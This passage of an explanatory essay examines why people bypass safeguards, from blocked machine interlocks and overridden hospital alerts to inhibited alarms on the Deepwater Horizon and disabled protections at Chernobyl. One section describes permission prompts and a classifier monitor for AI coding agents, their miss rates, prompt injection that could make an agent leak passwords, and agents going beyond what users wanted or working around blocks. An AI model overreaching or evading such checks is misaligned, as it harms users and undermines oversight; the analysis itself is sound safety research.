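- Moderate: nobody bypasses it yet, but at least one incentive exists.
- Low: there is no foreseeable incentive.

Five safety specialists in four Quebec plants applied the tool to 18 machines and 37 activities. Workers bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities, most often during adjustment, machining and troubleshooting. The specialists marked convenience as an incentive in 18 of the 20. In 17, they indicated that the work required removing the safeguard because the machine had no suitable operating mode. This supports the IFA method's emphasis on whether the task is possible.

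The researchers chose companies that were familiar with the problem, and the plants' own specialists chose the machines and activities, so the 20 out of 37 activities is not a general rate of bypassing. At the pulp and paper company, the specialist entered eight activities and reported bypassing in all eight. At the other three plants, the figure was 12 out of 29.

Calling the four levels a probability is also misleading, because only a safeguard that workers already bypass can reach the top two. Those two levels record current bypassing and don't predict it. At a horticultural company, the specialist marked 40 incentives to bypass a light curtain on a press during preventive maintenance, but it was rated moderate because nobody bypassed it. At the paper company, a fixed guard on a coating machine had two incentives but was rated significant because workers did bypass it.

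The number of incentives does not reliably predict bypassing either. At an iron and steel company, workers bypassed the interlocking guard on a wire-drawing machine when they dismantled, adjusted or cleaned it, but not when they pulled in a new wire, although the specialist had marked 29 incentives for each task. On a lathe at another company, the guard that workers bypassed did have the most incentives, with 12, compared with seven, one and none for the three that they left in place. Specialists probably differ in how readily they mark an incentive, which would make counts more comparable within a plant than between plants.

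Haghighi and colleagues report that the companies were 82% satisfied with the tool, based on 18 "yes" answers out of 22 after the researchers left out two unclear ones. One company answered that the tool was not appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing, which is its main purpose. The researchers collected their data in about two months, so the trial shows that specialists can use the tool, but not whether it predicts or prevents bypassing. A better test would be to go back a year later and see which of the "moderate" safeguards workers had begun to bypass.

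### What uneventful shifts teach

The first time an operator blocks a switch, he has to guess how likely he is to get hurt or caught. After a few weeks, nearly all his experience has been reassuring. Nobody has been injured, the foreman has walked past without a word, and the spare actuator is in the drawer for next time. His estimates of *p*, *q* and *E* all fall while he still saves 30 minutes a shift, so the safeguard soon seems unnecessary.

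Experience without an injury is much weaker evidence of safety than it feels. Suppose the operator in the example is wrong, and the true chance of injury is 1 in 5,000 per shift, ten times what he believes. He would still have a 62% chance of working ten years (2,400 shifts) without an injury, compared with 95% if he is right. Ten years without an injury is likely in both cases, so he can learn little from it about the true risk.

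A company with 20 such operators could find out whether the risk was high or low if it recorded which injuries happened on bypassed machines. Over the same ten years, it would expect about ten injuries if the risk was high and one if it was low.

Once bypassing is routine, managers may base production targets on what a shift produces with the switches blocked. Operators then need the 30 minutes to meet the target. An operator who restores his switch falls behind and appears to be performing poorly.

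Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described this kind of drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as taking place inside three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload is unacceptable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort, away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the boundary of safe operation. People vary how they work from day to day, and the variations that save time or effort tend to last.

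Rasmussen also explained why nobody notices the drift. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so removing one has no visible effect. Operators can run a machine with a blocked door switch for years without injury because they are careful and habitually stop the chuck before reaching in. Each person who weakens a layer relies on the other layers, often without knowing that colleagues have weakened those too. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they last. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and help people learn to cope near it.

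He based this picture on major accidents such as the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, in which a ship sailed with its bow doors open. His account of them is persuasive but hard to test, because people usually cannot tell where the boundary was until someone has crossed it, and workplaces that drifted for a while and then stopped do not produce accident reports.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, to hold back hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found erosion on a seal, which the design did not allow for. They analysed the damage and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and flights continued. They also accepted the erosion found on later flights, some of which was worse. In January 1986 a seal failed after a cold night, and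 the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept as normal something that outsiders would consider a departure from safe practice. She argued that managers had followed the rules for accepting risk, but their idea of an acceptable result had changed. She rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

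Taping a door switch differs from what happened at NASA, because most operators know that a rule forbids it and nobody at NASA had disabled a safeguard. In both cases, though, each uneventful use becomes a reason for the next. Vaughan studied a case that ended in disaster, but engineers also accept many odd results that turn out to be harmless, and the two would have been harder to tell apart at the time than in hindsight.

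Polet, Vanderhaegen and Amalberti brought the drift and the individual's decision together in *Modelling border-line tolerated conditions of use (BTCU) and associated risks* (2003). "Border-line tolerated" conditions are ways of working that the designer did not intend but the organisation has come to accept. In the benefit-cost-deficit model, an operator who removes a barrier gets a benefit, incurs an immediate cost, such as the effort of removing it, and risks a deficit, which is the harm if things go wrong.

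The formula above has the same parts, with injury and punishment as deficits. Separating costs from deficits helps explain why bypasses last. The operator feels the benefit and the cost every time and soon learns how large they are, but the deficit almost never occurs, so he has to keep imagining it.

### Habit, group norms and pride in skill

One objection to treating bypassing as a calculation is that a lathe operator may block the switch every morning out of habit. In the Quebec plants, safety specialists marked habit as an incentive in 11 of the 20 activities where bypassing occurred, as often as they marked saving time.

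The formula can plausibly explain how a habit of bypassing begins. An operator finds the door slow, blocks the switch and is better off, so the practice continues. But the formula doesn't describe a newcomer who learned the job on a machine with the switch already blocked and has never compared working with and without the interlock.

Group norms can also encourage bypassing, because an operator who keeps his door shut may slow down the whole shift or seem to criticise his colleagues. One could add this to the formula as a disadvantage of complying, and pride in working without a guard as a benefit of bypassing. But if every motive can become a term, the formula will fit any behaviour and no longer explain anything. Tomei comes close to this when he concludes that bypassing happens because there is something to gain, "whatever that gain may be perceived to be". The IFA table avoids this problem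 because the assessor writes down the benefits before anyone knows what the operators will do.

Norms and management may also explain why one factory has more bypassing than another, which the benefits of a particular task cannot. At the Quebec horticultural company, the specialist recorded weak management commitment and a lack of discipline for every safeguard, including fences that nobody bypassed, so those conditions cannot explain why workers bypassed some safeguards and not others.

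EUROGIP reported that two-thirds of respondents in the later German survey considered a clear management commitment against bypassing particularly effective. Such a commitment could make workers fear punishment, in which case they will go back to blocking switches when the foreman goes home. It could also persuade them that blocking a switch is bad work, so that they don't do it on the night shift either. The survey asked for opinions about what works, so its results don't show which effect occurs.

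There is less evidence that operators bypass interlocks out of pride in their skill. None of the Quebec specialists marked excitement about risk as an incentive, though specialists may not know, and few operators in the earlier German study admitted to it. Pride seems more often to lower operators' estimate of their own danger. The Quebec specialists frequently marked that experienced operators think they are less at risk than others. A skilled operator probably does keep his hands clear more reliably, but he can still slip, and he spends more time at the open machine than a cautious beginner would.

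The formula also assumes that an operator will accept any risk if it saves enough time, but some people won't. A machinist who has seen a colleague lose a hand may refuse to reach past a running chuck, however much time it would save.

Despite these objections, the formula predicts well where bypassing begins, since the tasks people name in surveys are mostly those where a closed door slows the work most or makes it impossible. It is worse at predicting when bypassing will stop. If operators weighed gains and losses afresh each day, a faster door or a better window would end the practice almost at once. But if habit or the expectations of the shift keep it going, spare actuators will stay in the switches until somebody removes them, even after the reason for them has gone.

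## Safeguards that interrupt when nothing is wrong

Operators also have a reason to bypass a safeguard that goes off when there is no hazard. Dust on the lens of a light curtain can stop a press that nobody is reaching into, and paint fumes can set off a gas detector. Engineers call this a nuisance trip, and the term covers false alarms as well as false shutdowns. Each one wastes time, disturbs sleep or distracts people. After enough of them, people stop treating a trip as a sign of danger, and they ignore the safeguard, work around it or switch it off. Nuisance trips therefore raise the benefit of bypassing and lower the operator's estimate of the risk.

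### Why most trips can be false

When hazards are rare, nearly all of an accurate detector's trips can be false. Suppose a hazard occurs in one shift in 1,000, and the detector catches 99% of hazards but also trips in 5% of safe shifts. In 100,000 shifts, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and trips falsely in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe shifts. Of its 5,094 trips, 99 are real, or about 2%.

The general formula for the share of trips that are real is

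$R = \frac{dh}{dh + f(1-h)}$

where *h* is the chance of a hazard in a shift, *d* is the share of hazards the detector catches, and *f* is the share of safe shifts in which it trips anyway. Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

| Case | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|
| Hazard in 1 shift in 1,000, 99% caught, 5% false trips | 1.9% |
| The detector catches every hazard | 2.0% |
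| False trips in only 0.5% of safe shifts | 16.5% |
| Hazard in 1 shift in 10 | 69% |
| Hazard in half of all trials, as in a laboratory test | 95% |

The share of trips caused by a real hazard depends mainly on the rate of false trips and on how common the hazard is. Catching the last 1% of hazards makes almost no difference to it. A detector may therefore do very well in the manufacturer's laboratory tests and still seem broken to the people who work beside it.

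An operator who works 240 shifts a year would see about 12 false trips a year and a real one about every four years, so he may change jobs before he sees a real one.

The operator still has reason to check when the detector trips, because a trip raises the chance of a hazard from 0.1% to about 2%. If he switches the detector off, all 100 hazards in the 100,000 shifts go undetected, instead of one. Checking every trip means about 50 wasted checks for each hazard found. If a check takes two minutes, that is less than two hours per hazard, which is worth spending when the hazard could kill someone. But if every false trip stops a chemical plant for a day, the plant loses about 50 days of production for each hazard found, and managers will want the trip disabled.

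### Barcode checks in hospitals

In many hospitals, a nurse scans a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine package before giving a drug. Software checks that the patient is due this drug at this dose and time. If the wristband is smudged or the package has no readable barcode, the check fails even though the patient and drug are correct.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff bypassed these checks. They observed and interviewed staff, took part in one hospital's analysis of possible failures, and examined logs of overridden alerts, according to a 2011 summary of the same title on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The study covered five hospitals and nearly 308,000 administrations of medicine, according to *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* in Today's Hospitalist.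 Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients charted and 10.3% of the medications.

The researchers found 15 types of workaround, with 31 causes. The causes included missing or unreadable barcodes and procedures that clashed with good care, such as having to wake a patient to scan the wristband. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the protocol of a later study, gives two examples of workarounds: sticking copies of patients' barcodes to the computer carts, and carrying several patients' medicines on one cart after scanning them in advance.

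These workarounds are riskier than an override. A nurse who overrides an alert leaves a record and knows that the software has not confirmed the patient. If she scans a copy on the cart, the software confirms the patient no matter who is in the bed, and the log shows a normal scan. The override figures therefore probably understate how often staff bypassed the check. The 10.3% is also a share of all medications, including the many that set off no alert, so it is not the share of alerts that nurses overrode.

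Koppel warned that leaving these problems alone could risk tens of thousands more deaths, but the study identified possible consequences of each workaround and did not measure how many patients they harmed. A nurse who overrides an alert about a torn label is usually giving the right drug to the right patient.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of qualitative studies, still lists the same causes: a lack of working barcodes, inflexible systems and a poor fit with clinical work.

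### Alerts about drug interactions

Prescribing software interrupts doctors in a similar way. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and displays an alert if it might interact with any of them. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

The newest systematic review of drug-drug interaction alerts, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It includes 44 studies found by searching five databases, and 25 of them reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of alerts on average (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

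*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a peer-reviewed analysis of 16 articles, found a higher average, 90%. It also found that nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance, so neither average is a good guide to the override rate at a particular hospital. Both reviews show, however, that doctors dismiss most of these alerts.

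A high override rate can be appropriate. If nine alerts in ten are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor may be right to override nine in ten. A more useful measure is how often doctors override alerts they should have followed, but the evidence on this is poor. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, which suggests that the studies used different standards for what counts as inappropriate. The reasons doctors enter don't help much either. One of the most common is "Will monitor", which a doctor might choose because she has ordered a blood test or because it is the quickest way to close the window. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients.

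*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives a plausible account of how false alerts lead people to miss real ones, in which overriding becomes a habit after many false alerts and then carries over to true ones. A study in British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, summarised in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, provides some evidence that the number of alerts matters. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But the nurses judged their own vigilance, and the study compared different nurses at a single point in time. A ward with many alerts probably also has sicker patients and less time for each, which could produce the same result.

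### The alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On an oil rig, a false alarm at night can wake a large crew. The Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when gas escaped from the well and exploded, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard.

According to the US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), when a detector found gas, alarms went off on the bridge, in the engine control room and at the driller's workstation. Someone at one of these stations then had to decide whether to sound the general alarm, which would warn everyone aboard.

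Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, testified that the crew normally kept a number of detectors in "inhibited" mode, in which a gas reading would appear on the control panel but no alarm would sound. According to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), Williams said this was to keep false alarms from waking the crew in the middle of the night. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that he had told his supervisors about the setting, and they replied that the orders were to keep it that way.

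Others disputed the importance of this. Transocean, the rig's owner, released statements from crew members who had heard alarms. *Critical Alarms*, an article on the shipping news site gCaptain, argued that inhibiting an alarm on this kind of system switched off only the automatic responses, and that the officers on watch still heard it. Williams and the Coast Guard say that an inhibited detector triggered no alarm at all. The crew statements fit either account, because only some of the detectors were inhibited.

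The bridge received several gas alarms before the explosion, but with the detectors inhibited, everyone else depended on the officers there to warn them. Standard procedure required the crew to sound the general alarm after two detectors activated, and nobody did. The Coast Guard thinks this may have been because BP and Transocean executives were visiting the bridge.

Sounding the alarm would probably not have saved the 11 who died. They were last seen on or near the drill floor or in a nearby pump room, and the drilling crew already knew the well was out of control. An earlier general alarm might have reduced injuries in the living quarters, one of the two areas where most non-fatal injuries occurred. But the Coast Guard puts both the blowout and the first explosion at about 21:50, so people would have had little time to get out.

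The designers' decision not to connect the rig's gas detectors to an automatic engine shutdown may have mattered more. The bridge crew had to shut the engines down by hand. The officer on watch had access to the control but no training or procedure that told her when to use it, and the engines kept running as gas reached the rig. The Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

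There was a reason to leave this decision to a person. A false shutdown would have been dangerous because the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well. Without them, the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. But if a designer leaves a shutdown to human judgement for this reason, the people on watch have to know when to use it.

The Coast Guard also describes a bypass that followed more directly from nuisance trips. Fans kept the air pressure inside the control panel for the blowout preventer, the large valve assembly meant to seal the well, higher than outside so that gas could not get in and meet a spark. If the pressure dropped, the panel's power shut off. Opening the panel's doors was enough to cause this, and somebody then had to clear and restart the panel. The crew had set the protection to continuous bypass to avoid these shutdowns. A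 crew member told the chief electrician that it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

With the bypass in place, gas could have entered the panel and reached an ignition source without the power shutting off. The investigators did not establish that this happened, and they could not identify the exact ignition source for either explosion. The claim about the whole fleet is one man's account of what another had told him.

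Real faults can also go unnoticed among many warnings. An audit for BP in September 2009 found the fire and gas panel at the driller's station showing many active alarm conditions, including an override of the detection system. The driller and his assistant on duty did not know about the faults.

### Permission prompts for AI coding agents

Programmers now face frequent interruptions of this kind from AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on the user's computer. An agent can delete the wrong files or send private data to an outside server, so its makers often have it ask permission before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every file write and every shell command, a text instruction to the operating system. On a large task, the user might have to click "approve" dozens or hundreds of times a day.

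Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission checks.

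All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and was explaining why it had changed the default. It has better data on its users than anyone outside the company, but it also chose what to publish.

Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't show that people approve without looking, just as a 90% override rate doesn't show bad prescribing. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they pay less attention to approval prompts than to other questions.

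The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

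The decline fits the idea that harmless prompts wear down attention, but it could also have appeared because the testers who reached 50 prompts had been clicking fastest all along. None of the testers was working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Developers who could lose their own work might be more careful, though they also see far more prompts over a year than a tester sees in one session.

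Anthropic has tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one of them, sandboxing, which runs the agent inside fixed limits that the operating system enforces. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and it can reach the internet only through a separate program that allows approved addresses. It runs commands inside these limits without asking, and the user gets a prompt if it tries to reach something outside them.

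A sandbox has to limit both network access and file access. Without the network limit, an agent that followed hidden instructions in a web page could send the user's passwords to a stranger. Without the file limit, it could alter system files and escape the sandbox. Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

In terms of the formula for *R*, a sandbox removes most of the safe cases from the prompts. The remaining prompts concern actions outside the sandbox's limits, which are more likely to be dangerous, so each deserves more attention. But users have to configure each new capability, and tasks that need wider network access don't fit inside the limits. A developer who keeps running into those limits has a reason to turn off the sandbox too.

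The other approach, which Anthropic calls auto mode, replaces most of the user's approvals with an automatic check. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

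When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. A false block is much less disruptive than a false prompt, since it usually takes the agent one more attempt and doesn't interrupt anyone. A later section covers agents that try to get around these blocks.

The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed, which leaves 110 that neither stopped. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

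Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Sessions in which users approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for 6.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. An AI model also did the grading.

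### Fewer false trips, more missed hazards

Designers can usually reduce false trips by making a detector less sensitive, but a less sensitive detector also misses more hazards. Knight (2019) describes a medical centre that raised its threshold for showing drug interaction alerts from "intermediate" to "severe". Doctors there no longer see intermediate alerts, most of which don't matter but a few of which do.

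Anthropic's classifier checks an agent's actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning through it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

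To see what this means in use, suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. This rate is invented, since Anthropic does not publish one. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 93 | 83 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Safe actions blocked | 8,492 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that are real | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage avoids more than 8,000 false blocks and lets through ten more dangerous actions. The stricter filter is safer if people leave it on all the time, but if they switch it off for more than about 11% of their actions, the two-stage version blocks more danger overall. With the manual prompts, users turned off the checks in a quarter of interactive sessions, so 11% is not hard to reach.

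The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode is an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

A designer can also vary the response to a trip with the severity of the hazard. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. These figures suggest that the reminders, which made up 42% of the alerts, interrupted doctors about 100 times for each prescription they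 stopped. The differences between levels don't prove that the labels made doctors more attentive, because the levels covered different kinds of error and a mandatory alert presumably leaves the doctor little choice.

Reducing the number of alerts may not be enough to get doctors to read them again. The 2024 review of drug alerts found high override rates even after hospitals had cut the number of alerts considerably. Doctors who have spent years closing alerts may keep closing them, and they have no easy way to tell that the remaining ones are better. A hospital that removes the weaker alerts can therefore immediately lose warnings about the few real hazards among them, but wait much longer for its doctors to start reading the rest.

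## The reactor protections disabled at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident is probably the best-known case of people switching off safeguards. Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing part of the fourth reactor's emergency power supply when the reactor's power rose out of control and explosions destroyed it. Thirty-one people died as a direct result. The first international report put most of the blame on the staff, who had blocked several protections beforehand. Later investigators found that plant procedures had permitted much of this, and that the blocked protections would probably not have prevented the explosion. The violation that did matter involved the control rods, and the operators had no instrument that could warn them of it in time.

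The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the two main international reports on the accident, both written by its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna that August. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revised INSAG-1. One annex to INSAG-7 is the report of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which compared the staff's actions with the plant's written procedures.

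### The test and the pressure to finish it

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must continue to circulate water through it. If the plant loses its outside electricity, diesel generators take over, but according to *Chernobyl* (Macleod, 2016), they needed over a minute to reach full speed. The designers planned to power the pumps in the meantime with electricity from the turbine, which spins for a while after its steam supply stops.

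Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 before anyone had tested this, which Macleod attributes to a deadline for meeting energy targets. A 1982 test on unit 3 had shown that the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. Engineers improved its control equipment and ran more tests in 1984 and 1985. In the 1985 test the voltage still dropped too quickly, according to David Mosey's account in Nuclear Engineering International, and the 1986 test was meant to try two new regulator designs.

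The staff scheduled the test for the end of a planned maintenance shutdown, so if they missed it, they would probably have had to wait for another shutdown. They began reducing power at about 01:00 on 25 April and were ready by 14:00. Then the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to keep supplying power, and they could not resume the shutdown until 23:10. A new shift took over at midnight, although the plant had planned for other staff to run the test.

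The evidence that this crew felt pressed to finish is indirect. Shteynberg's commission wrote that bonuses and penalties at Soviet nuclear plants favoured planned production over safety, and that a long-standing habit of reaching the set goal no matter what played a role that night. Macleod, who largely follows a book by Grigori Medvedev, writes that two operators wanted to abandon the test and that a deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, overruled and threatened them. Dyatlov describes a calm control room and a job that should have taken another 30 minutes, but he confirms that he decided to go on at low power.

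### Why the reactor was hard to shut down safely

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Water flowed through almost 1,700 vertical tubes in a large stack of graphite, and uranium fuel in the tubes boiled it. The graphite kept the chain reaction going by slowing down neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction from one atom to the next. The water carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. When more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and made still more steam. Other effects outweighed this feedback at high power, but not at low power.

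Physicists express such effects as reactivity, the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or die away. They often measure it in units of β, the small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. Above one β, the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, and power can multiply many times within seconds. In an RBMK with partly used fuel, losing all the cooling water added four to five β.

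Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods that absorb neutrons, and pushing them all in was supposed to stop it. But most of the rods had graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, there was 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second and took about three seconds to clear the water. In a 1991 article in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov cites calculations that this added about one β of reactivity on the night of the accident.

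Engineers had observed the effect in 1983, when they started up another RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The designers told the other plants in writing that they planned to limit how many rods could be fully withdrawn. They never imposed the limit, and according to Shteynberg's commission, nobody explained the danger to the operators.

### The emergency core cooling system

The emergency core cooling system was meant to flood the core with water if a large pipe broke. At 14:00 on 25 April, the staff closed its hand-operated valves, as the written test programme required. Mosey says this was to prevent the system from starting by accident, and Macleod adds that the planners seem to have feared the shock of cold water entering a hot core.

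In 1986 INSAG called the disconnection of the emergency core cooling system a breach of procedures, but by 1992 it had learned that the chief engineer could authorise the disconnection and had done so. Shteynberg's commission still counted it as a violation. One section of the operating procedures required the system to be ready whenever the cooling circuit was hot, while a separate document allowed the chief engineer to switch off its automatic start, which is nearly the same as disconnecting it. Using that permission therefore conflicted with the requirement to keep the system ready.

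The bypass also lasted much longer than anyone had planned. As operators closed the emergency cooling valves, the grid controller asked them to keep the reactor running, and nobody reopened the valves. The reactor ran at half power for another nine hours, and emergency cooling had been off for more than 11 hours when the reactor exploded. INSAG wrote in 1992 that the bypass could have been permitted only if the long wait had been part of the test, which it clearly was not.

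Disconnecting the emergency cooling system had no effect on the accident. The system would have started if sensors had detected a broken pipe in the compartments around the reactor. No pipe broke there before the tubes burst inside the core, which had no such sensors. Dyatlov adds that the explosion destroyed the system and left nothing for it to cool. Although he defended most of what his staff did, he agreed that the rules should forbid disconnecting emergency cooling even temporarily.

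### The trip on loss of both turbogenerators

Unit 4 had two turbogenerators, and a trip shut the reactor down if both stopped. One had been off since 13:05 on 25 April. The test began with closing the steam valves of the other, which would have shut down the reactor if the staff had not blocked this trip at 00:43:27 on 26 April.

Mosey and Macleod both write that the crew blocked the trip so that they could repeat the test if the first run failed. After several disappointing attempts, that would be an obvious incentive. There are two other explanations. Shteynberg's commission found that at 00:41 the staff had disconnected the second turbogenerator from the grid to measure its vibrations, which they could do with the reactor running only if they blocked the trip. Dyatlov wrote that pressure in the cooling circuit was falling. The operators might have needed to stop steam going to the turbine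 to hold the pressure up, and an active trip would then have shut down the reactor.

According to Dyatlov, the crew had also agreed at their briefing to shut the reactor down as soon as the test began, which would have ruled out a second run. But they let it run for another 36 seconds after closing the steam valves, and he says he did not know why the shift foreman waited. The delay is slightly more consistent with a plan to repeat the test than with his account. He had drawn up the test programme, so he had an interest in denying that he meant to keep the reactor running. The explanations can all be partly true. In each, the staff blocked the trip because it would have stopped them from doing something they wanted to do with the reactor running.

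Plant procedures allowed operators to block this trip when the turbogenerator was producing less than 100 megawatts of electricity, a tenth of the unit's full output. INSAG found in 1992 that normal procedures required them to block it at such low power.

INSAG-1 stated that the disabled trip "would have saved the reactor". INSAG withdrew this judgement in 1992 because the trip would have inserted the same faulty rods as the emergency button, which the crew pressed 36 seconds later. The explosion might only have come sooner. Dyatlov and Mosey make the same argument, though Mosey puts the difference at 39 seconds.

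This conclusion is likely but not certain. Shteynberg's commission found no increase in power during those 36 seconds and thought that an emergency shutdown would have damaged the core at any time after about 00:30. But it wanted further studies to confirm this, since nobody had calculated how conditions inside the core changed during that last hour.

### The steam-drum protections

Large drums above the reactor separated the steam from the water, and one trip shut the reactor down if the water in them fell too low. The trip had two settings, 600 and 1,100 millimetres below the normal level. Operators were supposed to select the 600 millimetre setting at low power, but they didn't, so the reactor did not shut down when the water fell past that level. The 1,100 millimetre trip stayed active throughout.

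This breach of procedure consisted of not changing a setting, which had to be changed by hand because the designers had considered automatic switching and decided against it. When the reactor reduced power in response to a fault, the water level normally dipped to the 600 millimetre mark, and an automatic changeover would have turned each of these reductions into a complete shutdown. To avoid these unnecessary shutdowns, the designers gave the operator a key and relied on him to use it. Shteynberg's commission thought that an engineering solution was feasible and that the designers had given priority to keeping the unit running.

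At 00:36:24, the staff also lowered the steam pressure at which the turbine would stop, from 55 to 50 kilograms per square centimetre. The procedures allowed either value. Soviet officials later wrongly counted this change among the disabled reactor protections.

INSAG thought in 1992 that the water-level trip would not have affected the accident. If the level passed 600 millimetres at around 00:34, when the plant's recorder showed large swings, the trip would have shut the reactor down almost an hour before the explosion. But Shteynberg's commission thought the rods had already become dangerous by then, so the shutdown could have caused the accident instead of preventing it.

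### The reserve of inserted rods

The last safeguard was a rule about how many control rods had to stay in the core. Engineers measured this quantity, the operating reactivity margin, in equivalent rods, so two rods each having half its full effect counted roughly as one. At full power the margin was supposed to be at least 26 to 30. Below 26, the chief engineer had to approve continued operation, and at 15 the staff had to shut the reactor down.

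The reserve shrank because of xenon, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons. At steady power the reactor burns xenon off about as quickly as it forms, but when power falls, xenon builds up for hours and operators have to pull rods out to keep the reaction going. At 07:10 on 25 April, the computer showed a reserve of 13.2, and the staff kept the reactor running. Shteynberg's commission assumed that this was a deliberate violation. Dyatlov replied that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods and that the true figure was above 15. The commission agreed that the calculation was unreliable, but still held that the rule had required a shutdown.

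By 23:10 the reserve had recovered to 26. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between two automatic control systems, the reactor's power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30. INSAG called this an operator error in 1986, but in 1992 it thought an equipment fault might have been the cause. As xenon built up again, the crew withdrew more rods and raised the power to 200 megawatts, about 6% of the maximum. Dyatlov decided to run the test at that level, although the test programme called for at least 700 megawatts.

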